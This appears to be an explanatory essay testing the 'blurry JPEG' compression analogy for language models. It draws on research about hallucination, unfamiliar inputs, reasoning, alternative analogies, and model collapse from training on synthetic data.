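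The theorem rests on a diagonal argument, in which all possible programs and all possible prompts are numbered. Any answer to prompt 1 counts as correct except the one program 1 gives. Any answer to prompt 2 counts as correct except those of programs 1 and 2, and so on. Each program is therefore wrong on the prompt with its own number and on every later prompt. Because the argument defines "truth" so that every program fails, the theorem doesn't explain why a model gets a birthday wrong.

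Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users send prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every prompt from 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user will encounter one only about once in a million prompts. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can make the probability of an error as small as desired, given enough correct examples from the same source as the prompts. Similarly, in Shannon's coding theorem, the short code leaves out a small share of messages, the rare ones.

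Suzuki and colleagues' learner memorises prompts and answers, and returns a blank for anything new. It works because, with enough examples, nearly every prompt that users send will already have appeared. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, and a guarantee that covered them all would need even more examples. The learner would also need room to store them, so the proof doesn't affect the limit that Guo and Li describe. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the data requirement can be huge, and say that realistic assumptions about language would reduce it. They argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

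Kalai and colleagues give a simpler reply: a model can abstain. They describe a system that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Kalai and colleagues never count "I don't know" as an error. In the diagonal argument, the list of programs includes one that says "I don't know" to every prompt, so from some point on its answer counts as unacceptable too.

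Abstaining can prevent false answers, but it leaves questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid all hallucinations by never answering, so the issue is how many questions it can answer and still be guaranteed not to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier proofs of a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

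Even a model that abstains often may do so on the wrong questions. In OpenAI's test, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and was still wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer. Knowing when to abstain can be easy. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in that language, while a model that knows some has to judge each question separately.

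## What happens when the input is unlike the training data?

Every compressed file has an original to restore, so a decompressor never needs a way to check whether it has the answer. A language model can be asked a new question, for which there is no stored original. If the model held only a blurred copy of its training text, it could return a passage from that copy or something between two passages, but there would be no particular reason to expect either to be right.

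### New wording, new combinations and new rules

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Many web pages explain how to decode such messages, and a user's request can depart from those pages in several ways:

- The wording can be new. The user asks a model to "nudge each letter of this note back by one", which is a familiar task in unusual words.
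- The combination can be new. The user wants the message decoded and its words sorted from Z to A. Both steps are familiar, but perhaps no page in the training text joins them.
- The rule can be new. The user invents a cipher that moves vowels by two places and consonants by five, explains it, and asks the model to encode a sentence.

When a question is worded in a new way, a model only has to treat different phrasings alike, as with the question about Peru's capital. An invented rule has no worked examples in the training text, so the model has to follow the instructions in the prompt.

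These categories overlap, since even the invented cipher relies on counting and the alphabet. Outsiders can't check what most commercial models were trained on, so researchers use public collections of web pages or code to estimate how rare a task is.

### The cost of coding the wrong source

Coding theory does make one firm prediction about unfamiliar input: a code fitted to one source costs extra bits on another. An outcome with a probability of 0.99 costs 0.015 bits, and an outcome with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.64. Suppose a model has learned that the last box on a form contains "yes" 99 times in 100. On forms like these, it needs about 0.08 bits per box on average. Another office words the question the other way round, so 99 boxes in 100 contain "no". The same model now needs

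0.99 × 6.64 + 0.01 × 0.015 ≈ 6.6 bits per box

The second office's boxes are just as predictable as the first's, and a model fitted to them would again need 0.08 bits. The extra 6.5 bits come from using the wrong probabilities, and this excess is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measured this penalty on real text. They took a megabyte of enwik8, a standard sample of Wikipedia, and reversed the characters in every line. SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, needed 2.877 bits per byte for the reversed text and 0.742 after a program restored the original order. Reversing a line loses no information, so both versions have the same entropy, and the entire 2.135-bit difference comes from worse predictions. The model did worse on reversed text than gzip does on ordinary Wikipedia text (2.58 bits per byte).

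A long code means the model gave the text a low probability, but we can't predict the model's answer from the code length alone. If the right answer takes 6.64 bits, the model gave it a probability of 1%, but the other 99% could be on a single wrong answer or spread over thousands. A surprising prompt can also be easy to answer. If a user pastes in 20 random letters and asks for an exact copy, the letters take about 94 bits the first time and almost none when copied. The extra bits needed for unfamiliar data can even decrease over the course of one input, which is how a model trained on text could compress photographs.

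### When the common version of a task wins

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that training models on next-word prediction would affect their performance even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They compared tasks that are common in web text with rare tasks of about the same difficulty. In one test, which used shift ciphers, they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which shift to undo, showed them an example, and gave them 100 encoded sentences for each shift from 1 to 25.

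Shift ciphers in web text mostly move each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places. Julius Caesar used 3, and online message boards use 13 by convention. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences encoded with each of these shifts, and fewer than 3% of those encoded with any other shift.

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
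| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The common formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful control, because ascending and descending order appear in web text about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other, so reversing an order was not itself the problem.

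The wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a simple cipher was 51% when the correct output was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The probability of the input had a weaker effect. Accuracy at encoding fell from 21% for likely inputs to 11% for unlikely ones. So the code length of the correct output predicted errors better than the code length of the input.

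These results are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. On the standard tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. It joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time.

When the tests got harder, o1 again did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It sorted lists of words that all began with "i" much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more reasoning tokens to join the second letters of words than to join the first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same. Training for reasoning had reduced the influence of common patterns but had not removed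 it.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, because the counts of the other two colours would then have to be equal, at zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3, and none of the starting differences (2, 2 and 4) is a multiple of 3, so no two counts can ever become equal.

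Changing the 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because the purple and yellow chameleons can then pair off and everyone turns maroon. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits like this one. They also reworded 64 of the easy versions, for instance by replacing the chameleons with fans of football clubs. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

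| Model | Original, all 97 | Easy version, all 97 | Original, 64 | Easy version, 64 | Easy version reworded, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All ten models in the full test scored 13 to 62 points lower on the easy versions. (The paper's text gives a smaller range, which doesn't match its table.) Many wrong answers closely followed the solution to the original puzzle, including GPT-4o's answers to 31 of the 97 easy puzzles and o1's answers to 22.

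All nine models tested on the reworded versions did better on them, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. The language model matches an altered puzzle with a famous one and gives the famous answer, as the Xerox photocopiers matched a 6 with a stored 8 and printed the 8.

But seven of the nine models scored lower on the reworded easy puzzles than on the hard originals. They had probably solved some of the originals partly from memory. On the smaller set, o3 was an exception and scored no lower on the easy version than on the original.

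### Facts the model has but doesn't use

When someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 questions in which a common association points to the wrong action. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The prompts use everyday words and state everything the model needs, so neither strange input nor lost detail explains the errors.

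A second test used pairs of similar scientists. Each of its 2,925 questions gave a biography that fitted both people, then a fact that ruled one of them out. In July 2026, models that had to choose between the two names without web search made errors on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the decisive facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The weights evidently held many facts that the models failed to use in the comparison.

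The paper attributes the errors to associations that occur more often in the training text. Its theorem shows that the more frequent association can determine the answer, but this result depends mostly on the assumption that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. The researchers didn't measure how often the associations occur in any model's training text. They tested a simpler explanation, that models tend to output famous names, but all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

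### Programming languages that few people use

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on programming languages whose rules rarely appear in training text. It posed the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five that programmers mostly treat as curiosities. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, while Shakespeare programs look like dialogue from a play. Each prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass all six tests to count as correct.

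The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unusual languages, the best result was nine problems (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. It had up to five attempts, with feedback from each failed run. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, whatever help it had.

The gap combines unfamiliarity with difficulty, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. The scores also don't follow the languages' rarity very closely:

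| Language | Public code repositories on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Scarcity of training text alone doesn't determine the results. If it did, scores would be higher in the programming language Brainfuck than in Befunge-98, and higher in Whitespace than in Shakespeare. The test shows that a model may know an algorithm in Python but be unable to express it under new rules. It doesn't measure how much of the failure comes from missing training text.

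### Problems that cannot be in the training text

In his 2023 essay, Chiang took GPT-3's poor arithmetic as a sign that the model had learned many sums but not the principles behind them. Arithmetic is a good test of this because there are 8.1 billion ways to add one five-digit number to another, and the web probably contains only a small share of them.

Researchers can apply the same idea to other tasks by generating problems at random. Malek and colleagues created logical formulas whose variable names were 20 random characters. For formulas with up to four levels of nesting, o1 picked the correct negation from four options every time. They also generated networks of 20 cities with transport links and prices, and asked for an itinerary within a budget. o1 solved every problem in at least one of five attempts when the trip had to include five cities, and 75% when it had to include eight.

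A blurred copy of the web can't contain these formulas or networks, and averaging stored passages would hardly produce an exact answer. The same reasoning applies to o1's success at joining the second letters of words. These models must be carrying out some procedure on the new input.

However, the procedure is not fully reliable. In a related test, o1 had to find which of four assignments of true and false made a formula true. With eight variables, its accuracy fell from 98% at a nesting depth of 4 to 80% at 8 and 43% at 12, where guessing would give 25%. Malek and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A pocket calculator doesn't lose accuracy this way, so success on small problems doesn't show that a model has an exact version of the rule.

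### Can compressed data be a program?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a compressed version can do more than reproduce the original. The earlier program for adding two numbers was a compressed version of a table, but it could also compute sums that weren't in the table. Chiang's essay similarly suggests that the best way to compress a file of arithmetic examples would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. On this view, a model's success on new problems shows that training found a program, and GPT-3's failures show that its training had not found the right one.

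The shortest program that fits the training text may rely on a coincidence, as in the earlier example of matching 0s and 1s. Yang and colleagues give another example in the same paper on recursive models. In each training graph, two marked points lie either exactly opposite each other on one loop or on separate loops. A rule that checks only whether a path connects the points will fit every training example, although the intended rule also requires measuring the distance between them.

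They then tested which rules small networks learn. The networks had to evaluate nested expressions such as

add(square(double(2)), 1)

keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network used chain of thought, which means writing every intermediate step into a single growing text that it could read in full. The other was recursive. For each subproblem, it opened a separate text, solved the subproblem there, and passed only the answer back. Both trained on the same computations.

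Given enough examples, the recursive and chain-of-thought networks both solved almost all new expressions of the kind they had trained on. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought network can imitate a recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters, so the Occam bound gives the recursive network little advantage. But the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and the results were very different on computations longer than any in training.

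| Length of the computation, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive network | Chain-of-thought network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest computations, the chain-of-thought network did no better than guessing one of ten digits at random, which would be right about 10% of the time.

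To find out what such a network had learned, the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. They then removed this match from the test data. The chain-of-thought network gave the planted value as its answer 92.7% of the time and the right answer only 7.0% of the time. The recursive network, which had no access to the planted value when it produced the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time.

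The results partly support the reply to Chiang. A trained network can contain a procedure that works on computations twice as long as any it trained on. But which procedure the network learned depended on what the researchers let it read at each step, not on compression alone. The training examples also showed how to divide each expression into subproblems, which nobody supplies for most real questions. Even the recursive network got worse when the subproblems were longer than those in training.

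### What reasoning steps, examples and tools add

A model that answers immediately must compute the answer in very few runs of its network. Writing intermediate steps gives it more runs and puts partial results into the text, where later runs can use them. The model learns to work in steps during training, but the steps it writes for a particular problem can be new.

*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compares how models from December 2023 and models from 2024 answered logic questions. The 2023 models usually answered with just "True" or "False", and they did better when the prompt added instructions, examples or a request to reason in steps. The 2024 models wrote about 100 times as many tokens without being asked, and a request to reason in steps changed their accuracy much less. Developers had probably built step-by-step reasoning into training or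 hidden instructions.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In the test with pairs of scientists, a higher reasoning setting cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.15%.

Models have also become better at answering without written steps. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning, where length is the time the task takes people. This estimate rises from about 0.05 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The GPT-5.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 62 minutes, partly because some tasks that take people a long time suit language models.

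Examples in a prompt can show a model what to do without changing its weights. They help most when the model can connect them with something it has already learned. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. In their own test, three worked examples hardly helped. Their table shows the average score rising from 1.3% to 1.5%, although their text reports a gain of 0.8 points.

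Tools supply operations or information that the model would otherwise have to produce itself. Qin and Zhang measured their value as the number of bits they save:

| What the system received | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A program that turns reversed text back round | 2.877 bits per byte | 0.742 |
| A list of the legal moves in a chess position | 9.828 bits per move | 6.545 |
| Relevant documents for a factual question | 24.46 bits per answer | 6.17 |
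| Irrelevant documents for the same questions | 24.46 bits per answer | 21.52 |

The saving of about 18 bits from relevant documents means the right answer became roughly 300,000 times as probable, as a geometric average over 100 questions. These experiments were small, but they show why a test should state which tools a system had. If a system can run a calculator, its correct sums are weak evidence of what its weights contain. The calculation of bits saved also leaves out the length of the tool itself.

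### Which versions can fail a test?

If a language model only returned approximations of stored text, it should fail on randomly generated problems. Results from o1 in 2024 and 2025 contradicted this idea as a general account of language models. The idea still describes some errors well, especially when a model answers an altered puzzle with the famous answer to the original.

A code fitted to one source uses more bits, on average, to encode data from a different source than a code fitted to the second source would. This is a theorem, so tests on language models can't refute it. The theorem is only about the number of bits, so using it to predict wrong answers requires a further assumption about how giving an input low probability leads to errors.

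The claim that weights contain compressed rules can be tested if researchers say in advance which rule a model has learned and where it should fail. Yang and colleagues could do this because they had planted the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues came close by counting how often each cipher appears in public web text before comparing the counts with accuracy. Guesses about the learned rule are harder to check for most commercial models because outsiders don't have the training text.

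The compression analogy can't be tested if its defenders choose the explanation after seeing the answer. If GPT-4 fails to join the second letters of words, they can say the detail was lost in compression. If o1 succeeds, they can say compression produced a program. To test the analogy, they would need to explain beforehand why one model should have the program and the other shouldn't.

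## Is there a better comparison than the blurry JPEG?

Several writers have proposed alternatives to the JPEG comparison, and an example helps show where these alternatives differ. Suppose a user asks a language model for a short biography of Nadia Brandt, an engineer who designed bridges in the 1950s. Two pages in the training text mention her, and one gives her birthday as 4 March.

Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) implies that the answer would be a blurred copy of those two pages. The model may have lost the birthday and filled in a wrong one, as the Xerox machines filled in wrong floor areas. But a compressed file opens the same way every time, so if the comparison is taken literally, a user who asks twenty times should get the same wrong birthday each time.

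### Frozen concentrate

A week after the essay appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow suggested a comparison to frozen orange juice concentrate instead, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A factory makes concentrate by removing the water, and the customer adds water back. In Fortnow's comparison, the water is randomness. He treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, and sampling adds new randomness. Wikipedia could have had many equally good articles on any topic, so a model only needs a description of the whole set, from which it can pick an article at random, and doesn't need to recreate the actual one.

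Fortnow links this to the Kolmogorov structure function. Look for the shortest program p that describes a set of m texts, one of which is the real text x, such that

length of p + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and log₂ m is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. This is a two-part code in which p describes the regularities in x and the choice from the set records the accidents. A lossless compressor keeps both parts, while the concentrate is p alone. For a thousand coin flips with 900 heads, recording the count takes about 10 bits, and picking one of the sequences with that count takes about 464. If someone discards the 464 bits and draws a new sequence with the same count, it will still have 900 heads, but not in their original positions.

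Nadia Brandt's biography should then have the right form but a different birthday each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, which fits this account better than it fits a stored wrong date.

However, the formula separates regular details from accidental ones, which doesn't tell us which details are true. A model can change an article's wording without harm, but if it changes someone's birthday, the new date is almost always false. Fortnow's ideal model avoids this because its set contains only articles that explain the topic well. But if all of those articles must be accurate, p has to include the birthday and every other fact about every other person, so limited capacity becomes a problem again. Fortnow expects real models to make mistakes, since no algorithm can find p in general and a usable p must also run efficiently. Concentrate is also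 a poor description of a model that can recite *Harry Potter*, because concentrating a text should remove its exact wording first.

The first commenter on the post defended Chiang by arguing that the original picture in his analogy stands for the knowledge and grammar in the training text, not the exact characters. If so, rewording the text still copies it faithfully, while getting a birthday wrong counts as damage. This interpretation removes much of the disagreement.

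### A simulator and its characters

"Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, treats a language model as an engine that runs scenes made of words. The prompt sets up the scene, and each new token moves it forward. The characters, called simulacra, last only as long as the text does. On this account, ChatGPT is a simulator that OpenAI has tuned to keep producing one character, a polite and rather long-winded assistant. Supporters add that "it only predicts text" describes how the model learned but may not accurately describe what it learned to do.

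Unlike the JPEG and the concentrate, this comparison explains why the same weights give such different answers to differently framed prompts. If the prompt has the model write as an obituary writer, its biography of Nadia Brandt will probably contain a date, because obituaries do. If the prompt has it write as a cautious archivist, it may answer that few records of her survive.

However, whichever character a model simulates, it cannot supply a birthday that is in neither its weights nor the prompt. The simulator comparison includes no quantities, such as bits per parameter or a threshold frequency, so it gives no reason to expect a famous engineer's birthday to be right and Nadia Brandt's to be wrong. It is also hard to test, because almost any answer suits some character.

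### A summary of what people have written

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models belong with writing, print, internet search, markets, bureaucracies and elections, and should not be treated as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of producers and buyers know into one number. It leaves out most of the detail, but people can still use it without understanding how the product is made. Farrell and colleagues also call large models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, so they extend Chiang's comparison more than they replace it.

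They add people to the comparison. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. If asked about Nadia Brandt, a model would have little to draw on and would fill the gaps with what people usually write about engineers of her time. The remedies they have in mind are institutions, like the editors, peer review and libel laws that developed around print.

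In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi compare models with libraries and languages, and also with markets and bureaucracies. A library keeps the page about Nadia Brandt intact, while a market price preserves nothing about any individual. Models keep some facts and lose others, and the comparison doesn't predict which.

Farrell and colleagues also attribute hallucinations to models having "no conception of truth and falsity". That would apply to both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, so it can't explain why o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers in OpenAI's test. The expectation about new situations also doesn't fit o1's success on randomly generated problems.

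| Comparison | What fills the gap where the birthday should be | Twenty identical requests | What should improve the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry JPEG | A damaged record | The same wrong date | More storage |
| Frozen concentrate | New randomness | Many different dates | A description that includes the date |
| Simulator | Whatever the character would write | Depends on the character | A more careful character |
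| Cultural technology | What people write about similar people | No clear prediction | More writing about her, or an editor |

The answers in the third column also depend on the decoding settings.

### Copies of copies

Chiang's essay also contains a prediction about future models. He expected OpenAI to make every effort to keep chatbot text out of the training data for GPT-4, and thought that this would support his comparison. Each time someone saves a JPEG again it loses more detail, and a photocopy of a photocopy is worse than the first. (The photocopy is the better example. Saving an unedited JPEG again at the same setting does little further damage, because the encoder has already rounded the numbers.)

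Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found an effect of this kind, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one in 1,000 biographies of engineers mentions beekeeping, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions beekeeping is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those biographies can't learn that engineers sometimes keep bees. After enough generations of models trained this way, nearly all the variety is gone.

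The model in this example has enough space. Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error: finite samples, networks too limited to represent the data, and imperfect training. They prove that finite samples alone are enough to cause model collapse. Because collapse would happen even to models that lost nothing in training, it is weak evidence that weights are a lossy copy, and the comparison to frozen concentrate predicts it just as well.

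In their main experiment with language models, the researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 34 after training on the real articles. It rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations when the researchers kept none of the original text, but got only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time. They generated the text with beam search, a method that looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the narrowing probably came from decoding.

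### Replacing data or adding to it

Throwing away all human text is an unrealistic way to train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. They trained networks with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Each network then generated a new collection of the same size for training the next.

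The loss rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this difference, because in a control experiment the replacement collections grew just as large and the loss still rose, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why keeping the old data helps. Each generation fits a linear formula to data that the previous formula produced, plus random noise. If each fit uses only the newest data, every generation adds the same amount to the squared error. If all the data are kept, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the formula by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The errors below are multiples of the first generation's error.

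| What each generation trains on | Error after n generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest data, always the same amount | n | 100 |
| Only the newest data, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| All the data so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. The other two grow without limit.

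This guarantee covers linear models only. In a test on photographs of faces, an image generator slowly got worse even with the real photographs still in the data, and it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes in its summary of the research that stability depends not only on repeated training on model output but also on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set.

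### Checking the copies

Developers can check a model's answers before training on them, whereas a photocopier can't sort good copies from bad ones. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation 30% of the time, and a program discards every wrong solution. The remaining solutions are all correct, and the check has added about 1.7 bits of information for each one it keeps (log₂ of 1/0.3).

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) notes that earlier work on collapse assumed no such filtering. Its analysis of a linear model shows that training on filtered output can improve a model in the short term, depending on how much text the model generates, how biased the checker is and how strictly it selects. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), other researchers have found in experiments that training on a checked subset can work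 much better than training on unchecked output and, in some settings, better than training on the full human-written dataset.

Checking model output against a narrow set of data can do harm, though. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that each hold little data and select model output by comparing it with that data. This selection removes variety and pushes the models towards collapse. For example, if an engineering firm kept only the biographies most like those in its own files, it would soon have none about beekeepers.

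Checking also works better for some subjects than for others. A program can check the solution to an equation by itself, but it needs an outside record to check Nadia Brandt's birthday. Filtering is therefore hardest for rare facts, which models also tend to lose.

### What developers do now

Chiang suggested judging a model by whether its developer was willing to train new models on its output. If the text wasn't good enough to train GPT-4, he argued, it might not be good enough for readers either. He wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if models began to produce text as good as their input, but he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

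Developers do now train on such text, which they call synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for Astra. OpenAI also used specialised models, for example to produce more data for languages and tasks where it is scarce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and images, some from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists AI-generated data.

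OpenAI and Anthropic combine synthetic data with web pages and other human sources. OpenAI and Google mention filtering for quality, and Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying data for its later Claude Sonnet 5.5. So developers seem to add synthetic data to human data rather than replace human data with it, and to select what they use. They probably also train on chatbot text by accident, since the web pages OpenAI uses run up to about May 2026.

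None of these documents gives the proportion of synthetic data. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* explains that developers who follow the European Union's official template, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, report which types of source they used but not how much of each, and that nobody audits the answers. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an academic project that grades the summaries, gave both the Astra and the Opus 5 summaries a D+ for usefulness.

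By Chiang's criterion, developers now consider some model output good enough. But the text they select for training may be much better than a typical answer, and a shortage of human data could also make them willing to train on model output. The documents don't cover GPT-4, so they don't show whether his original prediction was right.

### A warning about facts

Defenders of the JPEG comparison can reply that these objections miss its purpose. Chiang offered it to discourage readers from treating chatbots like people and to help them judge which tasks chatbots might suit. He considered blur acceptable when a chatbot restates information in other words, but not when it makes things up. A reader who takes the warning seriously will look up Nadia Brandt's birthday elsewhere, which is the right thing to do whether the model stored a damaged date, sampled a new one or invented one to suit a character.

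The blurry JPEG may be the best comparison for warning people that a language model can get facts wrong. Frozen concentrate sounds harmless, because reconstituted juice is still juice. If a model gives someone a false birthday, comparing it to a simulator makes the error sound like part of a performance.

But Chiang also made claims about how the program works, which the defence doesn't cover. He called hallucinations compression artefacts, described ChatGPT's writing as interpolation and proposed retraining as a test. Even the warning could be more precise, because blur spreads over a whole picture, while a model is much more likely to be right about a famous engineer than about Nadia Brandt. Farrell and colleagues give better guidance here, since they expect the most errors where people have written the least.
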